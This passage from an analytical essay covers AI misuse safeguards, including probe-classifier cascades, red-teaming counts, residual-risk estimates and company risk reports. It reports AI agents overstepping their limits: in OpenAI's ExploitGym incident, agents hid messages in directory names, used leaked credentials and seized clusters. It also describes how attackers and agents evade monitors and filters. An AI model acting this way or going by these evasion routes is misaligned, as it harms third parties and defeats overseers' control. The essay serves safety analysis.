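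The small classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining compute, so Anthropic could save little more by escalating less. It replaced the classifier with an activation probe. For an illustrative open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model. The production probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. With *c*₁ close to zero, the formula gives average compute of 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43. The paper reports the same eightfold reduction, and a total reduction of about 40-fold from the single classifier.

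When an exchange reaches the more compute-intensive classifier, Anthropic still uses the probe's score, giving it 55% of the weight in the final score. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, a probe and a classifier together missed fewer attacks than two classifiers together. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than the two classifiers' scores, so they were probably less likely to miss the same attacks.

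The team ran this system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. About one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated ended with a flag, so blocking every escalated exchange would have caused about 110 times as many refusals.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38 points from 2025 as the baseline. The newer paper's own version of the last-generation system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The computing overhead also depends on the main model. Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% applies to traffic for Claude Opus 4.0, and the same compute-heavy classifier would add a larger percentage to the computation of a smaller model.

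### What the red-teaming counts can distinguish

Anthropic paid people to attack each of the four systems. It counted a vulnerability as serious if it let an attacker get answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The costs, counts and refusal rates below come from Cunningham and colleagues. The last column gives a 95% interval, calculated from the counts by treating every query as an independent attempt.

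| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Plausible rate per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 10 to 32 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 to 32 |
| Cascade with a small classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 3 to 21 |
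| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.1 to 28 |

The systems clearly differ a lot in cost, but it is less clear how much they differ in strength. The newer system had two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, less than half the older one's rate of 13 in 695,000. But if the two were equally strong, the newer one would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability, and two more would have given it the second-highest rate in the table.

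Together, the three newer systems had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a result this favourable only about one time in 20, which is modest evidence that reading the whole exchange helped. There is almost no evidence about whether either cascade is weaker or stronger than running the single classifier on everything.

The true uncertainty is larger than these calculations suggest. One skilled attacker may send thousands of related queries, so the attempts aren't independent. Before testing the cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions and marking schemes, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. The systems guarded different Claude models. Some of these changes probably made attackers more effective, in which case the counts understate the improvement.

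Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the first cascade to answer all eight questions in detail. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. For a developer worried about well-resourced attackers, the experts' success matters more than the difference between five vulnerabilities and two. The 569,000 queries are mainly evidence about the people who took part. The final system, with the probe, had no known universal jailbreak when Anthropic described it in January 2026, but attackers had spent only about 1,700 hours on it.

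### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built a similar cascade for a harder kind of request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. Such requests look much like defensive security work and somewhat like ordinary programming.

The cascade has two thresholds for the probe's score. If the score is below the lower threshold, the request goes ahead, and if it is above the upper one, the system treats the request as an attack. Only requests that score between the thresholds go to a larger language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost.

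The error bars are wide, and those for many of the cascade's settings overlap. The error measure also weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare and Google DeepMind wants to avoid disturbing ordinary users. A system can therefore get a better score without catching more attacks.

Kramár and colleagues also report good results when the probe passes 8% of requests to Flash. If every request cost the same to check, this would cost about one twelfth as much as running Flash on all of them, so the figure of one fiftieth either comes from a different setting or reflects differences in request length. Length can matter a lot, because some test inputs ran to about a million tokens. A developer estimating its bill should measure *f* as a share of the text it has to check, since a few enormous requests could cost more than thousands of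 short ones.

The probes' most serious weakness also appeared on long inputs. The team trained most of the probes on short inputs because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. On long inputs, the simplest probe missed 99% of attacks and a more sophisticated standard design missed 88%, while Flash missed 6%. If Google DeepMind had put the simplest probe in front of Flash and tested the cascade only on short requests, it might have seen excellent results while losing nearly all its protection on long ones.

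New probe designs solved most of this problem without training on long examples. The one the team selected for further work missed 3% of the long attacks. It missed 42% of the attacks that an AI system had rewritten to avoid detection, while Flash missed 21%. A cascade would catch some of those misses by sending uncertain cases to Flash, but not the attacks that the probe confidently scored low. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers, who adjust their approach to the defence. Google has still deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, which seems reasonable because they take little compute and stop less determined attackers.

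### Later research on cheap checks

Research since January 2026 has mostly improved the cheap check or reduced the compute it needs. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that earlier probes often reacted to a few alarming words, so harmless technical discussions set them off. They trained a probe to require evidence from several parts of an exchange before raising an alarm. At a 1% false positive rate, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier designs. In a cascade, a developer could use that improvement to miss fewer harmful exchanges with the same compute, or to send fewer exchanges to the expensive check without missing more harmful ones.

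Probes may also improve as models grow. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 open models and measured how often a probe would rank a randomly chosen harmless example as more suspicious than a harmful one. In a test that used false statements as the harmful examples, this error fell from 18% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 5.6% on one with 72 billion. It followed a power law,

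*E* = *A* × *N*^(−*α*)

where *E* is the error, *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted to each family of models. In this family *α* was 0.22, so doubling the size cut the error by about 14%, and halving the error would take a model about 23 times as large. Larger models also needed far fewer labelled examples. The 72-billion-parameter model needed about 240 to get halfway from chance to its best performance, and the smallest needed about 8,200.

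This is encouraging because a probe can improve as the main model does, while a small separate monitor falls further behind. But Wu and Wei measured error on fixed test sets, and an attacker who adapts to the probe might find a larger model's probe no harder to fool.

Running many probes at once now also takes little compute. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) built tiny classifiers that apply simple logical rules to a model's internal signals. Running 1,000 of them together kept the model at 97% to 98% of its normal speed. They were right only about 80% of the time on average, so they could serve as the cheap check but not make the final decision. A developer could use them to watch for hundreds of different dangers, but the false alarms would add up. If each of 1,000 classifiers wrongly flagged one harmless exchange in 1,000, and did so independently, together they would send 63%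 of harmless exchanges to the expensive check.

A check can do badly on problems it was not designed for. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on records of AI agents at work. In some records, the harmful instruction came from material the agent had read, not from its user. On these cases, monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99. A monitor that is close to guessing and escalates 10% of traffic catches only about 10% of the misuse. A cascade that began with such a content monitor would therefore miss about 90% of this misuse, even with an excellent action monitor behind it, because the action monitor would only check the escalated cases.

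Agents also leave little time for the expensive check. In the same cases, Pramod and colleagues found that a typical agent completed the harm within two messages of its first harmful step. A chatbot can hold back an answer for a second while the expensive check runs, but an agent would have to wait before acting. Otherwise, the check might detect a theft only after it had happened.

### Blind spots in the cheap check

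A developer who can use a cascade has little reason to rely on the cheap check alone, or to run the expensive one on all traffic, if three conditions hold. The cheap check must miss very little, even when attackers know about it and try to evade it. It must escalate only a small share of traffic. The expensive check must be good at telling real danger from the cheap check's false alarms. Anthropic's system seems to meet these conditions against most people who might misuse a chatbot. It costs about a fortieth as much as the single classifier, and the red-teaming record contains no evidence that it is weaker.

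The conditions are much less likely to hold against skilled attackers. In their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its expensive check alone, because the cheap check screened out more false alarms than real attacks. They warned that this might not hold against an adversary. An attacker who finds a reliable way past the cheap check never triggers the expensive one, so even a small weakness in the cheap check could give them a significant advantage.

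Developers can easily overlook this weakness because nearly all the evidence they see comes from the expensive check. A developer who reviews thousands of escalated exchanges and finds that the expensive check judged 99% of them correctly still doesn't know whether the cascade works, because the exchanges that the cheap check wrongly passed look like ordinary traffic. Exchanges that never reach the cascade also look like ordinary traffic, as on the contractor platforms where Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run for eleven months.

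A developer can run the expensive check on a random sample of the exchanges that the cheap check passed, but this finds rare misses slowly. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them are harmful, and the cheap check misses 10 of those. If the developer rechecks one passed exchange in 1,000, it will find a miss about once every 100 days. Sampling is still worth doing because it would quickly expose a large failure, such as a probe that had stopped working on a new model, but it won't show whether the cheap check catches 90% or 99% of serious attacks.

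To learn that, the developer has to attack the cheap check separately. It can pay skilled people to get dangerous exchanges past the probe, tell them how the probe works, and count every exchange that gets through, even if the expensive check would have stopped it. The share of attacks the probe escalates is a ceiling on the share the whole cascade can stop. If the probe escalates only 90% of these staged attacks, the developer shouldn't claim more than 90% for the system, however good the expensive check is. Replacing the expensive check with a better one would waste money until the probe improved.

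For a few users or tasks, the developer can also skip the cheap check and run the expensive one every time. If these make up 1% of traffic, the average cost rises by at most 0.01 × *c*₂. For Anthropic's production system, where the average cost is about 0.055 × *c*₂, that would be an increase of less than a fifth. The increase would be reasonable for conversations in which a single miss could be catastrophic, provided the developer can identify them.

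## Estimating and accepting the risk that remains

A cascade that catches 93% of harmful exchanges misses the other 7%. More safeguards can shrink that share but won't bring it to zero. Before a launch, a developer needs to estimate the harm that could still happen, and somebody has to decide that the company can accept it.

### The basic estimate

The simplest estimate of residual risk is

*R* = *A* × *m* × *D*

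where *A* is the number of harmful attempts in a year, *m* is the chance that every safeguard misses an attempt, and *D* is the average damage from an attempt that gets through. In an invented example, 200 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a weapon. The safeguards miss 2% of them, so four people get help. If one in 1,000 of those who get help carries out an attack, and an attack costs society $10 billion, then *D* is $10 million and the expected harm is $40 million a year.

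Developers can measure the miss rate, *m*, best, because they can stage attacks and count the misses. They can also count the real attempts that their safeguards flag, but they have to estimate how many went unnoticed, and that estimate depends on *m*. A developer that flags 196 attempts and believes it catches 98% will conclude that there were 200 attempts and four got through. If it really catches only 80%, there were 245 attempts and 49 got through. Nobody can test *D* directly, so estimates of it rest on expert judgement about how much a model's help matters to someone who also needs materials, a laboratory and luck.

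An average miss rate can also conceal differences between groups. Suppose 190 of the 200 people are amateurs, whom the safeguards miss 0.5% of the time, and ten are experts, whom they miss 30% of the time. The average is still about 2%, but three of the four people missed are experts, who are more likely to complete an attack. A developer that estimates each group separately will get a higher and more realistic figure for the harm.

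Anthropic uses much the same formula for the risk that its models act against their instructions. According to thezvi, the company multiplies the probability of such behaviour, the harm it would cause, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. He agrees that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 report estimates the probability of several steps toward harm from new biological weapons: a 1% to 10% chance that a particular group makes a well-resourced attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range thezvi quotes is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce.

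The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. If a company's limit were 1 in 1,000 per decade, its risk could be anywhere from a twentieth of the limit to 20 times the limit. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, and he distrusts arguments that something is unlikely because it requires several unlikely steps. He also asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much help AI provides. It presumably should, and a developer deciding whether to pay for a better classifier would need to know how much the classifier changes that chance.

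### What a test without failures can show

A developer often has a clean test result and wants to know how small *m* could be. If a safeguard's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it stops all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With no failures in 300 trials, the true miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With no failures in 3,000, it could be 0.1%. To support a claim that its safeguards miss fewer than one attempt in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean trials, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000.

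The calculation assumes that the trials are a representative sample of the attempts the safeguard will face. Attackers break this assumption because they look for the weakest point, try again when they fail, and tell others when they succeed. A filter might stop all 3,000 requests in a test, and then one person finds a wording that works every time and posts it online. If 500 people copy it the following week, the miss rate for their requests will be close to 100%, even though the developer correctly calculated an upper limit of 0.1% from the test.

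The testers may also differ from the people the safeguard has to stop. If all 3,000 requests came from amateurs like the 190 in the earlier example, the test would not measure the 30% miss rate for experts. The counts from Anthropic's bug bounties have the same weakness. A test that finds no failures is still useful for ruling out frequent failures against ordinary misuse, but it is poor evidence that a safeguard almost never fails against people determined to defeat it.

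### Safeguards that fail together

Few developers could run 30,000 realistic attacks on a whole system. They could instead test each layer separately and multiply the miss rates, but the result is accurate only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. In the invented figures below, each ordinary layer misses 10% of attempts.

| Safeguards | Joint miss rate if failures are independent | Joint miss rate if a fifth of each layer's misses has a common cause |
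|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 1% | 2.64% |
| Three similar layers | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| Two layers and an unrelated backstop that misses 30% | 0.3% | 0.79% |

A common cause lets 2% of attempts past every ordinary layer. Each layer also misses about 8% for reasons of its own, so two layers both miss 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, of attempts this way. A third layer nearly eliminates the 0.64% but doesn't reduce the 2%. On its own, the backstop misses three times as many attempts as the third layer, yet adding it removes about three times as much risk, because it also stops most of the attempts that exploit the common cause.

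A developer can check whether two layers miss the same attacks by running the same staged attacks against each layer with the other switched off. If each layer misses 100 attacks out of 1,000 and they fail independently, about ten attacks should appear on both lists. Finding 26 would suggest a common cause like the one in the table. But the test can't reveal causes that are absent from it, such as a software setting that turns off both layers in production.

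Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine the same problem in alignment techniques, which aim to make a model's goals match what people intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, they check seven techniques against seven conditions under which such techniques tend to fail, to see how much the failures overlap. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, combining them would add no protection. For example, training on human ratings and training on AI ratings both reward behaviour that looks good to a judge. A model that behaves well only when it expects a judge could defeat both, but a sandbox would still limit what it could reach. Organisations can also make layers fail together, for example if managers facing a deadline cut short the testing of every layer.

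Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The four tests shared the same failure: the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the real internet. The same outside partner had built all four. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products, as is normal in such testing, so the tests had relied mainly on isolation to prevent harm.

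Repeated attempts can also go undetected for the same reason. Anthropic argues, in part, that a model would probably have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would catch it at least once. Suppose a monitor reads a quarter of a model's actions and recognises 40% of the bad ones it reads, so it catches 10% of bad actions overall. After 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the model makes all 20 attempts through a channel that the monitor doesn't cover, the chance is zero. thezvi reports that Anthropic's monitoring leaves out some internal use in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that a later filtering stage discarded most of the real problems in two of its evaluations. The argument from repetition also doesn't help much with an act that needs to succeed only once, such as stealing a model's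 weights.

The claims in a written safety argument can also share a common cause of failure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists eight claims about misalignment. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Someone who gave each claim a 95% chance of being true and treated the eight as independent would misjudge the argument, because one discovery about covert capabilities could undermine most of it.

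### Recording the risk in a safety case

Safety cases are meant to make such dependencies explicit. Shah and colleagues use the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which ties each case to one use of a system in one setting. So a case for a public chatbot doesn't cover the same model on another platform where the chatbot's filters don't run.

In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that a model isn't capable of the harm. This argument stops working when the capability tests saturate. The developer then needs what Shah and colleagues call a control safety case, which is based on the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through one for a hypothetical developer. The main claim is that the model, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of a particular large-scale harm above a set threshold. The developer divides this into smaller claims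 that it can test.

Its most useful idea is to measure effort as well as failures. The hypothetical developer pays people to attack the safeguards, estimates how much work it takes to get past them, and uses the result to model how many would-be attackers would give up. This avoids some of the trouble with the 3/*n* rule. A safeguard that everyone can defeat in 40 hours has a miss rate of 100% against a patient attacker, but it may still stop most people who would try. However, the estimate of how many would give up is a judgement, and it is harder to check than the number of hours an attack takes.

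The example also allows for risk that changes after launch. It assumes the developer needs one month to notice and fix a problem before the risk passes the threshold, though the month is an arbitrary stand-in for the developer's real reaction time. Suppose the threshold is 10 units of risk, the model starts at 6, and a newly published jailbreak adds 3 units a month. If the developer reacts within a month, the risk stays below the threshold at 9, but if it takes two months, the risk reaches 12. A slower developer therefore needs to launch with less residual risk, even if its safeguards are as strong as a faster developer's.

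A safety case can establish what risk remains, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it, and the record should include the decision and the name of the person who made it. For the invented weapons example, a good entry would state that the company expects four people a year to get past the safeguards, that this estimate holds as long as an expert needs at least 40 hours to defeat them, and that the chief executive accepted the risk on 3 March. It would also list the events that end the acceptance, such as a new model or a public jailbreak. Naming one person makes it harder for a committee to approve a risk that none of its members would have approved alone.

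### Who accepts the risk at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is fairly clear about who decides. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that judges whether safeguards are sufficient, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision, which includes accepting any residual risk. A safety committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The weakness is that the person who accepts the risk is also responsible for the launch date and revenue.

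Anthropic spreads the responsibility more widely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the chief executive, another senior executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, can each veto big advances in capability. He counts these vetoes among the parts of the policy that matter most, although Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not yet done so.

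Anthropic now also reviews a new model before its own staff use it widely. For Model 2, the unreleased system in the August report, the company started with limited use in places with better controls. According to thezvi, this review is much shorter than the one before a public release, consists mainly of discussions among senior people, and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. He suggests that the main review might belong at this stage, since internal use may be more dangerous than public release. That would delay research, but the company would decide whether to accept the risk before taking it.

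Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February concluded that the company's work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society, because staying at the frontier let it do various beneficial things, and the August report reached a similar conclusion. Even if this is right, it doesn't show whether a particular filter is good enough, because the benefits of a whole company would outweigh almost any single avoidable risk.

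### Anthropic's ratings in February and August

Anthropic summarises its residual risk in words. The table's February ratings come from Anthropic's report, and its August ratings come from reporting by Axios and thezvi.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
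| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible, for weapons of both kinds |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible, for weapons of both kinds |

No one, including Anthropic, has defined "very low" and "low" exactly, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold. According to the February report, the sabotage pathways that most concern Anthropic are those that could raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by half or more. A small chance of an outcome on that scale would matter much more than the same chance of an ordinary accident.

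The Next Web reports that Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating. The company raised the rating because it had become less certain. That is a sensible reason, since an incident nobody predicted is evidence against the method of prediction as well as against the model.

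thezvi disagrees that the arguments support "very low". He points out that Anthropic rates one component of the total, the risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, as low. A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating has to be at least low. He would be inclined to call it medium. He was also disappointed by the arguments themselves, which he had expected to be stronger.

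The February estimate, which rated the risk of sabotage as very low, was incomplete because nobody at Anthropic knew about one of the incidents, which had happened in January. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Anthropic's search of its test transcripts in July found the three other incidents but missed the batch containing this one. Staff found that batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

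Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring about how many such incidents there were, provided the first scan didn't miss transcripts the way the July search did.

Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review its draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review described the misalignment section as candid overall but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It disclosed that senior staff had argued on both sides about raising the rating, and it criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that would have been among the most informative. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but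 did not take the time to address them in more detail. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer of that company's models, although criticism that embarrasses the company is more credible than praise would have been.

### Eleven months without the weapons classifiers

The August report's most damaging admission was about Anthropic's use of outside contractors, which the February report had left out. Anthropic pays these contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. It first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but it did not run those classifiers on any of the contractors' traffic until April 2026. The Next Web reports that this traffic involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, and many of the firms that hired them did not screen people well enough to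 stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

The cause was a single flag, meant for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious traffic on the contractor platforms. Without those records, the later review could not catch what the classifiers missed. Tests on the public product would not have revealed the problem, because both safeguards worked there.

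A coverage gap like this is easy to include in the basic estimate once someone knows about it. If a classifier misses 5% of attempts where it runs, and 10% of attempts come through a channel where it doesn't run, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. Better training of the classifier could remove at most 4.5 of those percentage points, and the other 10 would remain until somebody fixed the flag.

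To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

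The sample of 30 is the weak part of this evidence. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, if staff found no misuse in 30 of 378 transcripts, the full set could still include about 35 bad ones. Anthropic also concedes in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the contractors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. That attacker's transcripts would most likely have been in the group that staff only sampled. Reading all 378 would have been little extra work for Anthropic, which had just scanned 133 million exchanges.

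In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had also exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

In February, Anthropic published a rating of "very low" for the weapons risk that its models posed. It now rates the risk at that time as low. It also believes the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar gaps exist, which is probably the more important revision. A developer that finds one unprotected channel by accident should raise its risk estimate to account for the channels it hasn't found. Similarly, thezvi says that if he heard someone had beaten Anthropic's classifiers, he would think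 there was a good chance they had gone around the classifiers rather than through them.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing all this, since The Next Web found nothing comparable from Anthropic's rivals. A "low" rating from a company that discloses its failures may well be more trustworthy than a "very low" rating from one that doesn't, though readers who compare only the ratings would conclude the opposite.

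### METR's reviews of the ratings

METR's reviews are the main outside check on these ratings. In May 2026, METR accepted the February rating for automated research only because of later evidence, and found the report's own support for it inadequate. Much of its criticism concerned the survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had agreed and were a random sample, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still disagree. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Using 15 answers raises the figure only to 18%, but the error makes the analysis harder to trust.

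METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic's February report focused on whether a model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI might substantially speed up AI research well before that, which could also add to the danger. Even a correct low estimate for full automation could therefore leave out part of the risk.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response and wrote an updated review to cover the changes. That review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is a good reason to assess the evidence separately from the rating, because a company can rate one model correctly for poor reasons, and the same reasons may lead it to rate the next one incorrectly.

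Outside reviewers have worked under quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarised METR's position that autumn as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

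For a further review in November, METR also had extensive non-public data and was free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which is the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had reported in August that its research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

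That disagreement matters in practice, even though both organisations call the risk low. Anthropic planned to have several stronger protections ready by the time a model reached the threshold, including complete logs of all critical AI development and ambitious research on security. In August, thezvi judged that the company was not close to finishing them. If METR's suspicion is correct, the protections were already overdue in July.

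## Delaying, restricting and withholding models

A developer whose stronger protections aren't ready can proceed without them, or it can pause training or delay or restrict a model until they are. In 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training and delayed a model, and Anthropic gave only a few partners access to a powerful model. Within months, after adding other safeguards, both companies released a comparable or stronger model to the public.

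### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills in sandboxes, and in the summer of 2026 it relied mainly on them to keep the models away from other people's computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the isolation failed. Models sometimes need to install software, so the sandboxes could reach an internal package service called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Agents began to use the service as a message board, and on 26 May one of them made it send requests to the internet.

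A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out Artifactory on 4 July. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had made a new board by writing messages into directory names.

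In ExploitGym, the test behind the incident, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Stuck agents looked for answers on outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet, and by 12 July agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's computing clusters. Most of them already had the flag but kept going because some had read that the grader also checked how a model obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

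OpenAI's security team found the agents after an alert on 19 July. By then, the agents also controlled one of the company's research clusters. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models had also hacked four other services. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so decisions about which products to launch could not have prevented it.

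OpenAI already had a much cheaper safeguard than a pause. It monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but it did not run those monitors on these tests. In later testing, the monitoring system it used by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That result may overstate how well monitoring would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. The tests also lacked simpler protections. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

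### OpenAI's pause

After the incident, OpenAI could no longer assume that its sandboxes would contain its models, and its monitors did not cover all the work inside them. It first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

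On 7 August, with much of this work still under way, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. Before work on Astra could continue, OpenAI required controls including isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. The company prioritised moving safety and alignment research to the new environments, but a significant number of other workloads were still waiting on 18 August.

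The two problems overlapped, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay each one caused. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, but later said it had paused for two weeks to harden its training systems after the incident.

OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring beyond the work it considered riskiest. The extended monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, it covered every use of tools, including ordinary work by OpenAI's staff. The monitoring system is a cascade that starts with activation probes.

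### What the pause cost

The overhead of roughly 20% applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson said customers would not be charged for the overhead, and that the company did not disclose what share of its computing power the monitored inference uses. The overhead would add 2% to OpenAI's total computing if that share were a tenth, and 10% if it were half.

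Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of the engineers who rebuilt the research systems, the staff OpenAI moved from other projects, and the delay itself. OpenAI said only that the delays and costs were great. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to ship new models soon and said the pause would affect later releases, so any lost revenue might not appear for months.

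Testing was probably a small part of the cost. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI estimates that part of its automated red teaming used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would be $400,000. The estimate excludes the models that carried out the attacks, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model.

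OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The hold lasted less than six weeks if OpenAI stopped the run as soon as it traced the breach on 20 July. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean giving a laboratory enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than imposing a delay of fixed length. The hold on the large run fits that definition, but OpenAI gave no figures for the requirements when it announced the restart, so it is hard to judge how demanding they were.

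### The evidence for releasing Astra

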